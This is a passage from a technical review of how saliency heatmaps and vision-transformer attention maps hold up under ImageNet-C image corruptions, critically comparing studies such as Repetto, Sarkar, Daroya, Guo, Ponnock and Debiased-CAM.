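Repetto and colleagues do not mention excluding images whose predictions changed in these tests, so a low average similarity might come from images that received a new label. For some networks, this cannot be the main cause. ConvNeXt's accuracy on the skin images was 93% both before and after the loss of contrast. If a prediction changed, at least one of the two answers was wrong, so at most about 14% of the predictions can have changed. The average similarity of ConvNeXt's Grad-CAM maps was only 0.60. Even if every image with a changed prediction had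 scored zero, the others would average no more than 0.70.

The chest X-rays gave a similar result. VGG16's accuracy was 95% on clean images and 96% after JPEG compression, so at least 91% of its predictions stayed the same. Its Grad-CAM maps for the clean and compressed images had an average similarity of 0.64. These two results are the best evidence that Grad-CAM maps can change considerably while most predictions stay the same.

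These results also count against the conclusion in FASS that the choice of attribution method matters much more than the choice of network. Under the same loss of contrast, Grad-CAM's similarity was 0.92 on ResNet-50 and 0.60 on ConvNeXt. In FASS, however, a smaller ConvNeXt had the most stable Grad-CAM maps of the four networks on ImageNet. The two studies used different images and damaged them in different ways, so each result may hold for its own case, but a ranking of networks from one study shouldn't be applied to the other.

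Repetto and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks overall. On ResNet-50, its similarity scores were nearly equal, at 0.62 under reduced contrast and 0.61 under JPEG compression and speckle noise, although accuracy differed by up to 17 points. It also scored 0.62 in a separate test on 100 skin images with tiny changes designed to disturb the heatmap.

SmoothGrad's score hardly depends on the corruption, so it may mostly reflect something else. The method adds fresh random noise each time it runs, so two runs on the same clean image would already give somewhat different heatmaps. That could account for most of the gap between 0.62 and 1. In Kowsar's benchmark, SmoothGrad had the worst sensitivity score of 11 methods on ResNet-50, at 0.773, which fits this explanation. Comparing two runs on each clean image would settle the question.

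The ranking also depends on the measure. Grad-CAM++ usually comes first on structural similarity, but SmoothGrad does better on Euclidean distance when the corruption is stronger. For JPEG compression on ResNet-50, the distance was 25.9 for Grad-CAM++ and 9.6 for SmoothGrad. A Grad-CAM++ blob covers a large area with high values, so even a small shift produces a large distance. The distance tends to be smaller for a map with few bright pixels because fewer large values can change.

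Repetto and colleagues therefore add a measure that tolerates small movements. They average each map over neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels, rescale the values so that they sum to 1, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(D_a \,\|\, D_b)$$

where $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the two resulting distributions and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Plain gradients look much better on this measure. Under JPEG compression on ResNet-50, they score 0.76, against 0.25 on structural similarity.

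Some of that improvement is real, because a highlight that moves by one pixel no longer counts as a miss. But two maps of unrelated fine noise would also score high, since averaging smooths both. We can't tell how good 0.76 is without knowing the score for such a pair.

The measures also disagree for transformers. Repetto and colleagues tested LibraGrad and AttnLRP, two attribution methods made for transformers. On skin images with reduced contrast, LibraGrad scored higher on $\rho$ for all four transformers, but AttnLRP scored higher on structural similarity for three of them. The study doesn't report the severity of its three corruptions, so we can't place its results on ImageNet-C's severity scale.

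### Rewarding heatmaps that change with the prediction

All these comparisons would favour a heatmap that never changes. Two groups tried to prevent this by also rewarding methods whose heatmaps change when the prediction changes.

Sarkar and colleagues multiply consistency by responsiveness. They tested six relatives of Grad-CAM on four networks, with 1,000 images from each of five datasets. For Gaussian noise on ImageNet pictures, the ResNet-50 scores were:

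| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.374 |
| HiResCAM | 0.344 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.236 |
| EigenCAM | 0.215 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 |

EigenCAM highlights the dominant pattern in the feature maps regardless of the class being explained. In the examples Sarkar and colleagues show, its maps stay almost the same even when the prediction changes. The measure was designed to give such methods a low score, and EigenCAM's low score is the study's most plausible finding.

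The numbers behind it raise doubts, though. Three of the six methods, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM, should give identical maps on ResNet-50. Sarkar and colleagues take the maps from the last convolutional block, where the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map. Draelos and Carin proved that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide there for this kind of network. XGrad-CAM replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted average, which gives the same result when the gradients are equal. The three methods should therefore get identical scores, but the table lists 0.374, 0.344 and 0.236. Inception v3 ends in the same way as ResNet-50, so its three scores should also match, but they are 0.382, 0.351 and 0.245.

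The scores also vary little with the type of damage. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, Grad-CAM scores between 0.364 and 0.378 for all eight perturbations, from faint blur to adversarial attacks. One would expect more variation, if only because an adversarial attack changes far more predictions than a faint blur does.

A separate test at low, medium and high strength should have shown whether heatmaps deteriorate as damage increases. The medium and high scores are identical to three decimal places for every method and every perturbation, which is not credible given how the settings differ. Salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white, affects 0.6% of pixels at medium strength and 1% at high strength, and JPEG quality falls from 50 to 10. The results also include separate low and medium scores for Poisson noise, which has no strength setting in this study.

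Some perturbations have no effect at low strength. A motion blur one pixel long leaves an image unchanged, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels does too once pixel values are rounded. Neither can change a prediction, so responsiveness can't be calculated, yet the paper reports a full set of scores for both.

EigenCAM's scores are the strangest. It leads at low strength with 0.64 to 0.76 for the natural perturbations, then drops to about 0.22. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the lead to its high consistency. But the score is consistency multiplied by responsiveness, and neither can exceed 1, so a score of 0.76 requires a responsiveness of at least 0.76, which is far from unresponsive. At the higher strengths, a responsiveness at chance level (0.5) would imply a consistency of only 0.43, even though the maps supposedly hardly change. The explanation doesn't fit the scores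 at low or higher strengths, so this study only weakly supports ranking Grad-CAM++ first.

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, combine the same two properties differently. Their consistency $C$ is the average structural similarity of heatmaps when the prediction stays the same. Their sensitivity $V$ is the average of one minus that similarity when the prediction changes. The final score is the harmonic mean:

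$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2\,C\,V}{C + V}$$

A method with a consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5 scores 0.62. A heatmap that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so it scores 0, compared with 0.5 under Sarkar and colleagues' product.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on eight networks and five datasets of objects, birds, flowers and satellite images. They applied one change to each image, such as blur, contrast, brightness, rotation or mirroring, choosing its type and strength at random. They reversed any geometric change in the heatmap before comparing heatmaps. To get more cases where the prediction changed, they also compared each finished network with versions saved earlier in training.

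Grad-CAM had the highest overall score, 64.7%, and came first in 65% of the combinations of network and dataset. BlurIG, a version of Integrated Gradients that moves from a blurred picture to the sharp one, scored only slightly lower at 63.2%, and ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 61.3%. On ResNet-50 alone, BlurIG did better than Grad-CAM, averaging 60.7% over the five datasets against 58.5%.

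Grad-CAM++ came last overall at 54.6% and averaged only 43% on ResNet-50, the network on which Sarkar and colleagues rank it first. The two studies use different images, corruptions and similarity measures, but their scores are meant to reward the same two properties, so at least one of the scores measures those properties poorly.

Grad-CAM did worst on bird photographs, scoring 44% with ResNet-50, compared with about 62% on each of the other datasets. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas miss the small details that distinguish species.

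That may be true, but the score also penalises a correct heatmap if the predictions before and after corruption rest on the same region. For example, blur can make a sparrow look like another species, and both predictions may depend on the bird's head.

We can also learn little from COSE about how heatmaps respond to unfamiliar corruptions, which ImageNet-C is meant to test, because Daroya and colleagues trained the networks on the same kinds of changes they used in the test. They did so deliberately, arguing that nobody can say how an explanation should behave on images unlike the training data.

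The study also leaves unclear how heatmaps change as corruption gets stronger. According to the text, they become less consistent and more sensitive, mainly for changes to colour and sharpness, but the caption of the accompanying graph describes the opposite trend.

### How close the tests come to ImageNet-C

The five studies together touch eight of the 15 corruptions, counting close relatives such as Gaussian blur for defocus blur. Their strengths often fall below ImageNet-C's mildest level:

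| ImageNet-C corruption, severity 1 to 5 | Tětková and Hansen | Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | Sarkar and colleagues | Repetto and colleagues | Daroya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.08 to 0.38 | – | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.10 | – | – |
| Shot noise, 60 to 3 particles at full brightness | – | – | Poisson noise, no setting | – | – |
| Impulse noise, 3% to 27% of values | – | – | 0.05% to 1% | – | – |
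| Defocus blur, radius 3 to 10 pixels | – | – | Gaussian blur, 0.1 to 0.5 pixels | – | Blur, random strength |
| Motion blur | – | – | 1 to 15 pixels long | – | – |
| Brightness, raised by 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.37 to +0.37 | Multiplied by 1.5 | – | – | Random strength |
| Contrast, down to 5% at severity 5 | – | – | – | Strength not given | Random strength |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 to 7 | – | 40 | 80 to 10 | Strength not given | – |
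| Glass blur, zoom blur, snow, frost, fog, elastic transformation, pixelation | – | – | – | – | – |

Sarkar and colleagues tested much milder blur and salt-and-pepper noise than ImageNet-C uses. Their strongest Gaussian blur has a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels. The mildest defocus blur in ImageNet-C, a disc with a radius of 3 pixels, has a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels in each direction. Their strongest salt-and-pepper noise affects a third as many values as the mildest impulse noise in ImageNet-C.

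Two of the studies use speckle noise, which is one of ImageNet-C's validation corruptions. Much of the evidence that heatmaps are unstable comes from rotations, shifts and changes of hue, which aren't in ImageNet-C.

Some of the missing corruptions could affect heatmaps in unusual ways. Snow and frost add new shapes to a picture, which a classifier might start to use. Glass blur shuffles the fine texture that many networks rely on.

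The larger gap is in testing faithfulness. Of the five studies, only Tětková and Hansen's includes a removal test, and they ran it on clean photographs. A good place to start testing corrupted images would be ConvNeXt on skin images, where accuracy stayed at 93% when the contrast dropped but the Grad-CAM maps moved. Hiding the newly highlighted regions and measuring the drop in confidence would help show whether the network had changed what it relies on or the heatmap was wrong.

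## What happens to the attention of vision transformers on ImageNet-C?

Corruption can move a vision transformer's attention to different parts of an image. Some training methods make the attention steadier and also lower the network's error on ImageNet-C, but a controlled comparison from 2026 suggests that steady attention alone doesn't make a network robust. Even on clean photographs, attention maps don't reliably show what the network used for its answer.

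### From patches to attention weights

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with 768 colour values. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position, because the attention layers would otherwise ignore the order of the patches.

Each attention layer then mixes the tokens. It computes three new lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another give a score for how much the first should take from the second, and softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. With the lists stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and keys of length $d$, the layer computes

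$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The softmax part is the attention map, a 196 × 196 table. Row $i$ contains the weights that token $i$ gives to all the tokens, including itself. Most layers have several attention heads, each with its own table. The network adds the attention output to the old tokens and passes the sum to the next layer.

### Why an attention map may not explain the answer

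Attention weights are part of the network's computation, so they don't have to be estimated, unlike LIME's coefficients. But a weight only gives the proportion of a token's value that the layer passes on, not the effect of that value on the prediction.

Suppose a token puts 70% of its attention on a patch of grass and 30% on a patch showing a dog. If it received all the attention, the grass patch would add 1 to the score for "dog", and the dog patch would add 10. With the actual weights, the grass patch adds 0.7 and the dog patch adds 3, so the dog patch makes up 81% of their combined contribution with only 30% of the attention.

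Deeper in the network, the token for a patch of grass may also contain information about the dog from earlier layers. Some information bypasses attention because each layer adds its output to its input tokens. An attention map is also the same whichever class one wants to explain. Attention Rollout, a common way to summarise attention across a whole network, multiplies the maps of successive layers and accounts for the bypass, but it ignores the value vectors and the class.

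*Inhibited Self-Attention* (Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) shows photographs that a transformer classified correctly and very confidently, although its attention-based relevance maps highlighted the background. The transformer may have used the background as a shortcut, or it may have used the object and the maps failed to show this.

NLP researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains predictions. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) separates that dispute from a question that matters more for ImageNet-C, which is whether good-looking attention is a sign of a robust network.

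### Attention concentrated on a few patches

Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, examined FAN, one of the most robust transformer designs at the time. In FAN's attention maps, nearly all tokens attended to the same few patches, a pattern the researchers call token overfocusing. When they added Gaussian noise to an image, the set of important patches could change entirely.

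To measure the shift, they used the cosine similarity between the attention weights $a$ for the clean image and $b$ for the corrupted one:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity can drop much more when attention is concentrated. If a token's weights on three patches change from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the similarity is only 0.26, but if they change from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), it is 0.97. FAN's similarities were very low across ImageNet.

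Guo and colleagues made two changes to the network and its training. One is token-aware average pooling (TAP), which mixes each token with its neighbours before the attention step. Three of its four branches average over neighbours at different distances, and the fourth leaves the token unchanged. A small predictor sets how much each branch contributes for each token.

The attention diversification loss (ADL) is a training penalty for tokens that all attend to the same patches:

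$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat A_i\cdot\bar A}{\|\hat A_i\|\,\|\bar A\|}$$

$\hat A_i$ is row $i$ of the attention map without its small weights, and $\bar A$ is the average of these rows. With 196 tokens, the standard setting keeps only weights of at least 2/196, which is twice the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly. The penalty is 1 if all rows are identical and falls as they become more different. Training uses the average penalty over all layers.

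Both changes lowered the mCE. The last three columns give corruption errors, and all values are in per cent:

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 83.9 | 46.1 | 40.1 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| + TAP | 84.3 | 44.9 | 36.0 | 52.7 | 48.9 |
| + ADL | 84.0 | 44.4 | 35.6 | 50.8 | 47.8 |
| + both | 84.3 | 43.7 | 33.9 | 51.3 | 46.8 |

Together, TAP and ADL also lowered the mCE of three other transformers by 1.9 to 2.5 points. Each one alone made FAN's attention steadier, and ADL had a much larger effect than TAP.

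It is less clear that the steadier attention produced the gains. The three noise corruptions and pixelation account for more than half of the total improvement, and TAP used alone gave slightly worse results on defocus blur and glass blur. One would expect the same pattern if averaging neighbouring tokens smoothed out noise, regardless of any change in attention.

Guo and colleagues also applied TAP to only some layers, since overfocusing is mild in the early ones. Applying it to the first 30% of layers lowered the mCE by 0.4 points, and applying it to the other 70% lowered it by 1.1 points. They take this as support for their account, but the gain per layer is nearly the same.

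With ADL, the attention maps developed a strong diagonal, meaning that tokens attended mostly to themselves. Guo and colleagues attribute the added stability to this pattern. But a strong diagonal can keep the similarity high even when a token's attention to the rest of the image changes completely. If a token puts 90% of its attention on itself and 10% on one other patch, and noise moves that 10% to a different patch, the similarity is still 0.99.

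### A transformer against a convolutional network

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) had earlier suggested that attention helps on corrupted images. It compared a large vision transformer, ViT L-16, with BiT, an enlarged ResNet. Both had been pretrained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs, and their accuracies on clean images were almost equal, at 85.2% for ViT and 84.7% for BiT. The transformer's mCE was 45.5%, compared with 58.3% for BiT and 76.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

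The transformer misclassified about 36% of the corrupted images and BiT about 46%. The transformer's lead was largest on glass blur (42% error against 64%) and smallest on contrast (44% against 45%). At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, two transformers with larger patches got only about 9% of images right, while the BiT networks got 16% to 24%.

Paul and Chen attribute the transformer's lead over BiT to pretraining and attention, but BiT also differs in using two normalisation techniques that the transformer lacks. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* that these techniques can greatly change how easily an attack fools a network.

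Paul and Chen made Grad-CAM maps for eight ImageNet-C pictures at various severities. For the transformer, they rearranged the last attention block's output into a grid. They argue that the transformer keeps its focus under corruption, but concede that BiT's maps may look more appealing.

The eight examples were all chosen from pictures that the transformer classified correctly and BiT did not. They can't show how often a transformer's heatmaps hold up under corruption, and the comparison can't separate differences between the networks from differences between right and wrong answers.

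### Corrupted patches and adversarial patches

Gu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a small transformer, DeiT-small, and a ResNet-50 of similar size with exactly the same settings. They took 10,000 photographs that both networks classified correctly and corrupted randomly chosen patches with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. In a separate test, they computed adversarial patches designed to cause an error. The table gives the share of images that each network then misclassified:

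| Changed patches, out of 196 | ResNet-50 (%) | DeiT-small (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| 160 corrupted | 43.4 | 22.1 |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2 | 100 |

The transformer handled corrupted patches better than ResNet-50 did, but adversarial patches much worse. In example Attention Rollout images, it gave less weight to corrupted patches that covered the object, but an adversarial patch drew its attention. On average, the adversarial patch contained 2.0% of the total in the transformer's gradient map, about four times the patch's share of the image area, compared with 0.4% for ResNet-50.

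Ignoring corrupted patches helps a vision transformer only if some patches are clean. With 160 of the 196 patches corrupted, the transformer made half as many errors as ResNet-50, but with all 196 corrupted, as on ImageNet-C, it made nearly four fifths as many. This fits the explanation by Gu and colleagues. Another possible reason for the difference is that the corrupted squares lined up with the transformer's own patches. Each damaged square therefore initially affected only its own token, while a convolutional filter mixes pixels across the borders.

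Two further experiments tested the role of attention directly. In the first, Gu and colleagues divided all attention scores by a number $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. For example, if one of 196 patches has a score of 8 and the rest score 0, that patch gets 94% of the attention without the division and 22% with $T = 2$. Dividing the scores made the transformer harder to fool and barely reduced its clean accuracy. The second experiment used Mixer, a network that also works on patches but has no attention. One adversarial patch fooled it on only 31% of images, about the same as ResNet-50.

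Together, these results are good evidence that attention causes the weakness against adversarial patches. Neither experiment used natural corruption, so something other than attention could still explain the transformer's advantage there.

### Attention from repeated reconstruction

Shi, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction*, replaced ordinary attention with a method called VARS. It tries to rebuild a layer's input $x$ from as few templates as possible:

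$$\min_u\; \tfrac12\|Pu-x\|_2^2+\lambda\|u\|_1$$

The columns of $P$ are the templates, and $u$ gives the strength of each. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many templates, so the reconstruction keeps patterns that fit a template and tends to leave out scattered noise. The layer improves $u$ over three rounds, then adds the reconstruction to its input. Shi and colleagues show that ordinary attention is closely related to a single round without the second term.

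The templates can be fixed after training, computed afresh for each image, or both. The researchers tested all three versions in DeiT and in RVT, a transformer built for robustness. They also compared RVT's attention maps with the eye movements of 15 people looking at about 1,000 photographs:

| Attention | DeiT, mCE (%) | RVT, mCE (%) | RVT, match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0 | 60.4 | 0.50 |
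| VARS, fixed templates | 69.8 | 61.8 | 0.74 |
| VARS, templates from the image | 64.9 | 58.7 | 0.63 |
| VARS, both | 62.5 | 58.3 | 0.68 |

The version with fixed templates matched human gaze best but had the highest mCE on both networks, so a plausible attention map does not guarantee robustness.

The gain on RVT is also smaller than it looks, because Shi and colleagues had simplified the attention in their baselines. The original RVT scored 58.2%, so the best version of VARS only recovered what the simplification had lost. On DeiT, that version clearly beat the original network's 71.1%.

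The VARS paper's evidence on attention under corruption is a set of maps for one photograph of an aeroplane. With heavy snow added, ordinary attention highlighted the snow, while VARS with either kind of template still highlighted the plane.

### Does steadier attention reduce errors?

TAP, ADL and VARS all change what a network learns as well as where it attends, so their lower errors don't show whether the change in attention is responsible. Ponnock tried to separate the two effects by training three groups of small transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. The first group copied the attention maps of a teacher network, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and learned everything else from scratch. The second started with all of the teacher's weights and trained freely from there. The third had no teacher.

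| Student network | Similarity of clean and corrupted attention | Share of clean accuracy kept on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Copied attention | 0.81 | 71% |
| Copied weights | 0.74 | 75% |
| No teacher | 0.75 | 72% |

The students with the steadiest attention kept the smallest share of their accuracy. The last two ImageNet-C figures come from one network each, so the exact order may change with more networks, but steady attention clearly did not give those students an advantage.

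One of these students also kept only 65% of its accuracy when training stopped early, compared with 71% after the full schedule. Its attention, measured by how similar the rows of its maps were, had settled long before. Ponnock concludes that the robustness probably comes from the features (the information in the tokens), which take a network longer to learn.

He then added the ADL penalty of Guo and colleagues to the students that copied attention. The strongest setting changed the similarity between rows by more than half of the difference between the first two groups. Accuracy on four sets of naturally different images did not change consistently, although a test with three networks per setting could have missed an effect of a few points. On ImageNet-C, one network with a moderate penalty kept 71.0% of its accuracy and one with the strongest penalty kept 69.5%, compared with 70.7% for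 a fully trained network without the penalty.

This doesn't refute Guo and colleagues, because ADL made attention much steadier under corruption in their networks. In Ponnock's, copying the teacher kept attention steady, and the penalty hardly changed that. His experiment therefore tested whether more varied attention helps, but not whether steadier attention does.

A more direct test would be to run a network on a corrupted image using the attention weights from the clean one. If accuracy recovered, the shift in attention would be a cause of the errors; otherwise, the corruption would be damaging the values that the attention mixes.

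Two other recent studies changed the attention formula. One of them, *Your Attention Matters* (2025), compared five kinds of attention in a vision transformer. Ordinary softmax attention often had high accuracy, but it lost more accuracy under corruption than doubly stochastic attention, in which the columns of the attention map add up to 1 as well as the rows. Every patch then receives the same total attention, so this result supports the concern about overfocusing.

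Van der Wal and colleagues subtract a second set of weights from the ordinary attention weights. The second set is largest for the patches with the lowest scores. On clean images, this raised the share of the strongest attention that fell on the object by more than 25 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed, from 78.9% to 79.0%. The new networks had the best relative mCE in each comparison on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy for the hardest group rose from 81.6% to 83.8%, a modest gain compared with the large change in the attention maps.

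Most research on image corruptions measures only the loss of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) finds little work that traces this loss to what happens inside the network.

### Heatmaps of transformers under noise

Attention Rollout can look very stable because its maps are nearly flat and don't single out any region. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found this on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, where Attention Rollout had a sensitivity score of 0.09 (lower is more stable). Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 on the same network and 0.19 on a convolutional one. A few extreme images dominate the 17.18 average, and on Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

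*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps of clean and corrupted malaria images for a set of networks that included a vision transformer. The correlation between the maps was above 0.9 under mild corruption. As the corruption got stronger, both the correlation and the networks' confidence fell.

Heatmaps also shift when a transformer's decision stays the same. *AtomEx* (2026) added noise to 43 beagle pictures and measured how much the regions each explanation marked before and after overlapped, where 1 means identical regions. Depending on the explanation, the average overlap ranged from 0.58 to 0.94 at a noise level of 0.02 and from 0.39 to 0.83 at 0.05. The transformer kept its decision on every picture at both levels. If these levels are standard deviations on the usual scale from 0 to 1, even the stronger noise is milder than anything in ImageNet-C.

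## Can heatmaps be made to hold up, and does that help the people who read them?

Training can make a network's heatmaps for corrupted images look much more like its heatmaps for clean ones, and people rate the repaired heatmaps highly. The evidence that repaired heatmaps improve people's decisions is weak, and the studies did not test whether people notice when the network is wrong. Other methods make heatmaps more stable through adversarial training or a new formula, but their tests hardly cover the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

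### Training a network to reproduce the clean heatmap

Debiased-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses two networks. The first trains on clean photographs, and its Grad-CAM maps become the targets for the second. The second trains on a corrupted copy of each photograph, learning both to classify the object and to reproduce the first network's map of the clean original. For the blurred photograph of the man with a fish, it has to predict "Fish" and produce a map that highlights the fish.

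The training loss has one term for each task, plus an optional third:

$$L = L_y(y,\hat y) + \omega_M\,L_M(\tilde M,\hat M) + \omega_b\,L_b(b,\hat b)$$

- $L_y$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, where $y$ is the correct label and $\hat y$ the prediction.
- $L_M$ is the mean squared difference between the clean map $\tilde M$ and the map $\hat M$ that the second network produces for the damaged picture.
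- $L_b$ is the squared error of the network's guess $\hat b$ at the strength of the damage, $b$. It lets one network handle many strengths.

The constants $\omega_M$ and $\omega_b$ weight the last two terms. Suppose a map has four cells, the clean map is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and the network produces (0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0). The squared differences are 0.64, 0, 0.64 and 0, so $L_M$ is 0.32.

People normally compute Grad-CAM after training. Zhang and colleagues build the computation into the network as layers with no weights of their own, so that during training an error in the map can be traced back to the filters that caused it. When they prevented this tracing and simply added the map error to the label error, both accuracy and heatmaps improved less.

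*AR2* (2025) also aligns the heatmaps of clean and corrupted pictures, but it uses the heatmaps as a training signal to make networks more robust to common corruptions, not as explanations for people.

### Five tests on damaged pictures

Zhang and colleagues compared three networks in each of five tests. The ordinary network trained only on clean pictures. The fine-tuned network also trained on damaged pictures, but only to predict the right output. The third used Debiased-CAM. The researchers scored each heatmap by its Pearson correlation with the ordinary network's heatmap for the clean version of the same picture.

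| Task | Pictures | Damage | Effect on heatmap similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 13,395 photographs from ten ImageNet classes | Gaussian blur | Debiased-CAM gained up to 6 times as much as fine-tuning |
| Recognising activities | 44,902 wearable-camera pictures | Gaussian blur | Up to 229% above the ordinary network, against less than 44% for fine-tuning |
| Writing captions | 123,287 everyday scenes | Gaussian blur | Up to 224% above the ordinary network, but low for all networks |
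| Recognising activities | The same wearable-camera pictures | Orange or blue colour shift | Better than the ordinary network, while fine-tuning made it worse |
| Recognising snow, sun and other scene attributes | 4,584 outdoor pictures | Daytime blended into night | Debiased-CAM's heatmaps changed least |

Fine-tuning made the network more accurate on blurred pictures, but its heatmaps were still far from those for the clean pictures. In the colour test, fine-tuning barely changed task performance and made the heatmaps worse. Debiased-CAM improved both task performance and the heatmaps. In the first test, its gain on the label task was up to 2.3 times that of fine-tuning, so the added heatmap requirement did not reduce accuracy. The wearable-camera blur results showed the same pattern with four convolutional networks.

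The fine-tuned network's heatmaps may still be correct. The network might have learned that a man standing with his arms held out often appears in images labeled "Fish", in which case a faithful heatmap would highlight the man.

The tests also used the same kind of corruption as the training, so they can't show whether a network that learned to repair its heatmaps under blur would also repair them under snow.

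Zhang and colleagues tried other ImageNet-C corruptions only in pilot studies, for which they give no figures. Snow, fog and frost changed the ordinary network's heatmaps moderately, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression changed them a little, and brightness and contrast hardly changed them. They conclude that heatmaps may not need repair for changes in brightness and contrast. That won't be true for every network, since a loss of contrast considerably changed ConvNeXt's Grad-CAM maps in the skin-image study by Repetto and colleagues.

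### Two studies with blurred pictures

The first user study tested whether people find the repaired heatmaps more fitting. Thirty-two people recruited on Mechanical Turk saw ten labelled photographs and used a 5 by 5 grid to mark the parts that mattered most for the label. They then saw a version of each photograph with no blur, weak blur (σ = 16) or strong blur (σ = 32), along with three heatmaps, and rated how well each heatmap represented the label.

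These blurs are strong by ImageNet-C's standards. If a picture 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to the usual 224, σ = 16 becomes about 3.6 pixels and σ = 32 about 7.2. The benchmark's defocus blur has a standard deviation of 1.5 to 5 pixels in each direction.

On blurred pictures, people rated the clean-image heatmaps 7.83 out of 10 on average. The repaired heatmaps averaged between 6.00 and 7.21, depending on the blur, and the unrepaired ones between 3.05 and 4.98. The grid choices ranked the heatmaps in the same order. Repaired heatmaps matched those choices 69% to 79% as well as the clean-image heatmaps did, and unrepaired ones only 21% to 44% as well.

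This is good evidence that the repaired heatmaps are plausible, but the choice of pictures favoured this result. Zhang and colleagues picked photographs whose clean heatmaps fitted the label, whose unrepaired heatmaps visibly missed the object under strong blur, and whose repaired heatmaps fell roughly in between. The ratings show that people notice the difference, but they don't measure how often it occurs. The study also didn't ask participants what the network had used, which they could not have known.

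The second study looked at decisions. Its 155 participants each saw seven pictures from a supposed smart camera that blurs its photographs for privacy. Each picture came with the camera's label and one heatmap. Participants spread 100% of likelihood over ten possible labels and "others", then rated the heatmap. They rated it again after seeing the sharp photograph. The table gives the results before that:

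| Measure | Weak blur, unrepaired | Weak blur, repaired | Strong blur, unrepaired | Strong blur, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels chosen (%) | 18.2 | 9.5 | about 20 for all heatmaps | about 20 for all heatmaps |
| Likelihood given to the correct label (%) | 75.4 | 82.8 | about 69 for all heatmaps | about 69 for all heatmaps |
| Fit with the label (1 to 10) | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
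| Helpfulness (−3 to 3) | 0.15 | 1.56 | −0.49 | 0.60 |

Under weak blur, people with repaired heatmaps made about half as many errors. But the 1,085 trials were spread over nine conditions, or about 120 each, so the difference was only roughly 11 wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues set a strict threshold of p < 0.001 because they made many comparisons. The p-value for the overall effect of heatmap type on correct labelling was 0.043, well above this threshold, while those for the effects on the ratings were well below it.

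The study also had no condition without a heatmap, so it is unclear whether repaired heatmaps helped people find the object or unrepaired ones misled them. One participant wrote that they would not have recognised the object without the heatmap, which supports the first explanation. Another thought an unrepaired heatmap made the picture clearer, then saw the sharp version and realised that the heatmap had marked the wrong place.

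The results under strong blur are more worrying because people found the repaired heatmaps more helpful than the unrepaired ones but did not make better decisions with them. Some said they had gone along with the camera because they had no other information to use. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether people decide better.

### Does a repaired heatmap show what the network used?

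The main objection to Debiased-CAM is that a network could learn to produce the expected heatmap without relying on the expected evidence. People would then trust the network's answers because of a heatmap that shows little about how the network reached them.

The method can be partly defended because its heatmap is still a Grad-CAM map, computed from the network's own feature maps and gradients, so training can change the heatmap only by changing the network. Inception v3, the network in the object test, ends in the same way as ResNet-50, so its Grad-CAM map closely follows how much each grid cell contributes to the class score. The gain in accuracy also suggests that the network learned to use information in the blurred object.

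But a network could carry information about the man into the grid cells over the fish, and this would lower the loss. The heatmap would then highlight the fish even though the answer still depended on the man. This is a real concern because, in earlier results with clothing on misleading backgrounds, training improved the heatmaps far more than the networks' behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues ran no removal test, so their results can't show whether the repaired heatmaps are right. One could cover the fish in the blurred photograph, then the man instead, and compare how much the score for "Fish" drops each time. If covering the man lowers the score more, the repaired heatmap is wrong, however well it matches the heatmap for the clean photograph.

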